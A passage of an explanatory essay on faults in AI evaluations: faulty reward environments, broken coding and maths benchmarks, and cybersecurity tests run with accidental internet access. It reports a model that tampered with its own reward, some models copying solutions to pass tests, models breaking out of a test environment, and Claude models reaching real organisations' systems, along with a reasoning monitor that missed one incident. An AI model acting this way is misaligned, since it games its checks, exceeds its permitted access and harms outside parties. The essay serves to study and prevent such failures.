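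To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model would take harmful actions to complete a task and would tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Faulty environments can therefore cause serious misbehaviour, although this model had much more exposure to them than it would have had from a mixture in which roughly a tenth are faulty.

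An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, mentions an eleven-month classifier gap, relevant to chemical and biological risks, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A classifier raises no alert when it misses something, and also when there is nothing to catch. Engineers can tell these cases apart by regularly sending it examples it should catch, just as a developer can seed a rater's queue with known items. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the software also cut passages short without any warning.

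### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, writes a repair, and passes if the repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 older problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI removed the problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

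OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the screening missed many faults. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer working from the description could only guess. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.

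The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had not necessarily done anything wrong. The tests became unfair when someone reused them to evaluate a model without giving it that discussion.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way, as the replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing any AI analysis, which guards against automation bias.

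FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In a May 2026 note on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after a human review, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

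| Test | Items that people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which one model often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, which software flagged | 27.4% (AI agents and a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) of the 731 broken |
| FrontierMath | Problems flagged in an AI-assisted review of the set | Errors in 42% of the original 350 |

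The SWE-Bench Pro reviews left out the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged, so they do not show how many faults it missed. They also included no tasks known to be sound, so they do not show how often engineers call a sound task broken.

In a reply to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader reported auditing the whole set independently and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI also counted solvable tasks whose tests are so lax that incomplete repairs pass. Leaving out the tasks for which that was the main fault reduces OpenAI's two figures to about 23% and 25%, which is closer to the reader's range.

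Experts can also interpret the same requirement differently. FrontierMath's writers were supposed to make answers hard to guess. One contributor said in the LessWrong discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that they had treated this as a critical constraint, but noted that another, Daniel Litt, had written that he did not fully internalise it.

### Why auditors start with the failures

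When a model fails a test problem, the problem itself may be faulty, and this is more likely the better the model is. Suppose 50 of 500 problems are faulty, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones but only 10% of the faulty ones. It fails 45 of each, so faulty problems make up half of its failures, though they are only a tenth of the set. If a later model solves 98% of the sound problems and still fails the same 45 faulty ones, it fails only 9 sound problems, and faulty ones make up five sixths of its failures.

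Auditing failures therefore finds faults quickly but gives a misleading estimate of how common they are. The 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified make up 16% of the full set, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. If 5% of those were faulty too, the overall rate would be 20%, far below the 59.4% found among the audited problems. Epoch AI had earlier judged the error rate to be relatively low, but now marks the test "Flawed" on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*.

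Even a 16% share of faulty problems matters when the best models' scores are close together. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for real improvement. Success on an unfair problem can reveal that a model has seen the answer, so some of that rise may not reflect better ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning drew on its knowledge of the project's release notes.

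An audit of failures also misses wrong answers that pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed repairs that the automatic grader had accepted, and would have rejected many of them. Not all of these were wrong answers, since a maintainer can reject a repair for its style, but the result shows that passing the tests is a lower standard than satisfying the maintainers.

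The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, although OpenAI's reviews found that at most 72.6% of them were unbroken. The model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, making up at least 7.7% of the public set. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copied solutions could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

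If a developer repairs only the problems that models fail, scores can rise but the undeserved passes remain. A fairer audit would check all the failures and a random sample of the passes. Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 problems, and auditors find 50 faulty problems among the failures and 2 in a random sample of 50 passes. At that rate, about 16 of the 400 passed problems are faulty, which brings the total to about 66, or 13% of the set.

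### Evaluations with an open internet connection

A mistake in setting up a test can also harm people outside it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

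The models were supposed to be working in a closed simulation built by an outside company, Irregular, and were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

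Anthropic found that nobody had checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. It also found that the instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

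In its post of 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked outside evaluators of pre-release models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices, and adopted them itself:

- Keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways round it.
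- State what is in and out of scope, as instructions instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope, and alert a person.

The advice about wording is good error-tolerant design. If someone misconfigures the environment and leaves internet access on, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction.

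Both Anthropic and OpenAI had concentrated their monitoring elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had focused on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the greatest risks.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account. It later reported that its search had overlooked some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but after further tests it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what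 Claude believed.

### Looking for latent conditions

Xiao and colleagues describe Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator who stops at the last person to make an error will therefore miss most of the ways to prevent the next accident. In the internet case, retraining whoever misunderstood the set-up would not add the missing checks. It would be more useful to ask how a wrong setting could go unnoticed from January to July.

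One mistake is to let several defences rely on the same belief. The instructions stated that the environment was closed, and people who believed this had little reason to watch for traffic leaving it. Bowkis and colleagues describe this danger of shared assumptions in safety research. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. The monitor would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

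Anthropic says its response followed the practice of "blameless postmortems", in which investigators ask how the system allowed an error instead of whom to punish. People are more likely to describe their mistakes if they won't lose their jobs for doing so. But investigators already know the outcome, so warning signs look more obvious to them than they did to the people involved. An early account that blames everything on the set-up can also be wrong, as Anthropic's revised explanation shows.

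### Remedies from other industries

Hospitals, airlines and power stations have long used independent double checks, checklists, near-miss reports and staged starts. AI developers have begun to use versions of all four, but none of the accounts above compares projects that used one of these remedies with similar projects that did not. The experiment with 80 faulty environments shows the effects such faults can have, but it does not show which remedy prevents them.

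In an independent double check, a second person does the work without seeing the first person's result. Even for hospitals, a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether two people checking a medicine make fewer errors than one. The history of SWE-bench Verified is also discouraging, since three engineers had reviewed each problem before the audit. Reviewers who have read the official solution may overlook a hidden requirement, such as a function name, because it seems obvious once they have seen it. A better check might be to have an engineer solve the problem from the description alone and then run the tests.

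Checklists have stronger support, but their effect varies. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, Alex Haynes and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff introduced a safety checklist. David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists a few years later. Staff may have ticked the boxes without making the checks. Anthropic's list of steps before an evaluation would have the same weakness if people filled it in from memory, so software should test the connection wherever it can.

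Near-miss reporting collects errors that could have caused harm but did not. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for aviation since 1976, and pilots who report promptly receive some protection from penalties. AI development has plenty of suitable cases. Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations, for example, found faulty settings that models had made use of without compromising any outside system. Sharing such cases can help other developers, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But somebody has to act on the reports. The independent auditor of SWE-Bench Pro told the test's maintainers about the faults and received no reply.

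In a staged start, operators run a system at a small scale and check it before going further. Anthropic and OpenAI both restarted their paused work in stages. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments off until people could review them, and OpenAI moved safety work to its more secure systems first. A developer could start every training run this way, pausing after the first few hours while someone reads a random sample of outputs.

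A larger random sample of outputs can catch rarer faults. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, the chance that it appears in none of n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal a model that writes nothing but explicit text, and would miss a fault affecting 10% of outputs only about once in 200 attempts. But it would miss a fault affecting 1% of outputs about 60% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 outputs.
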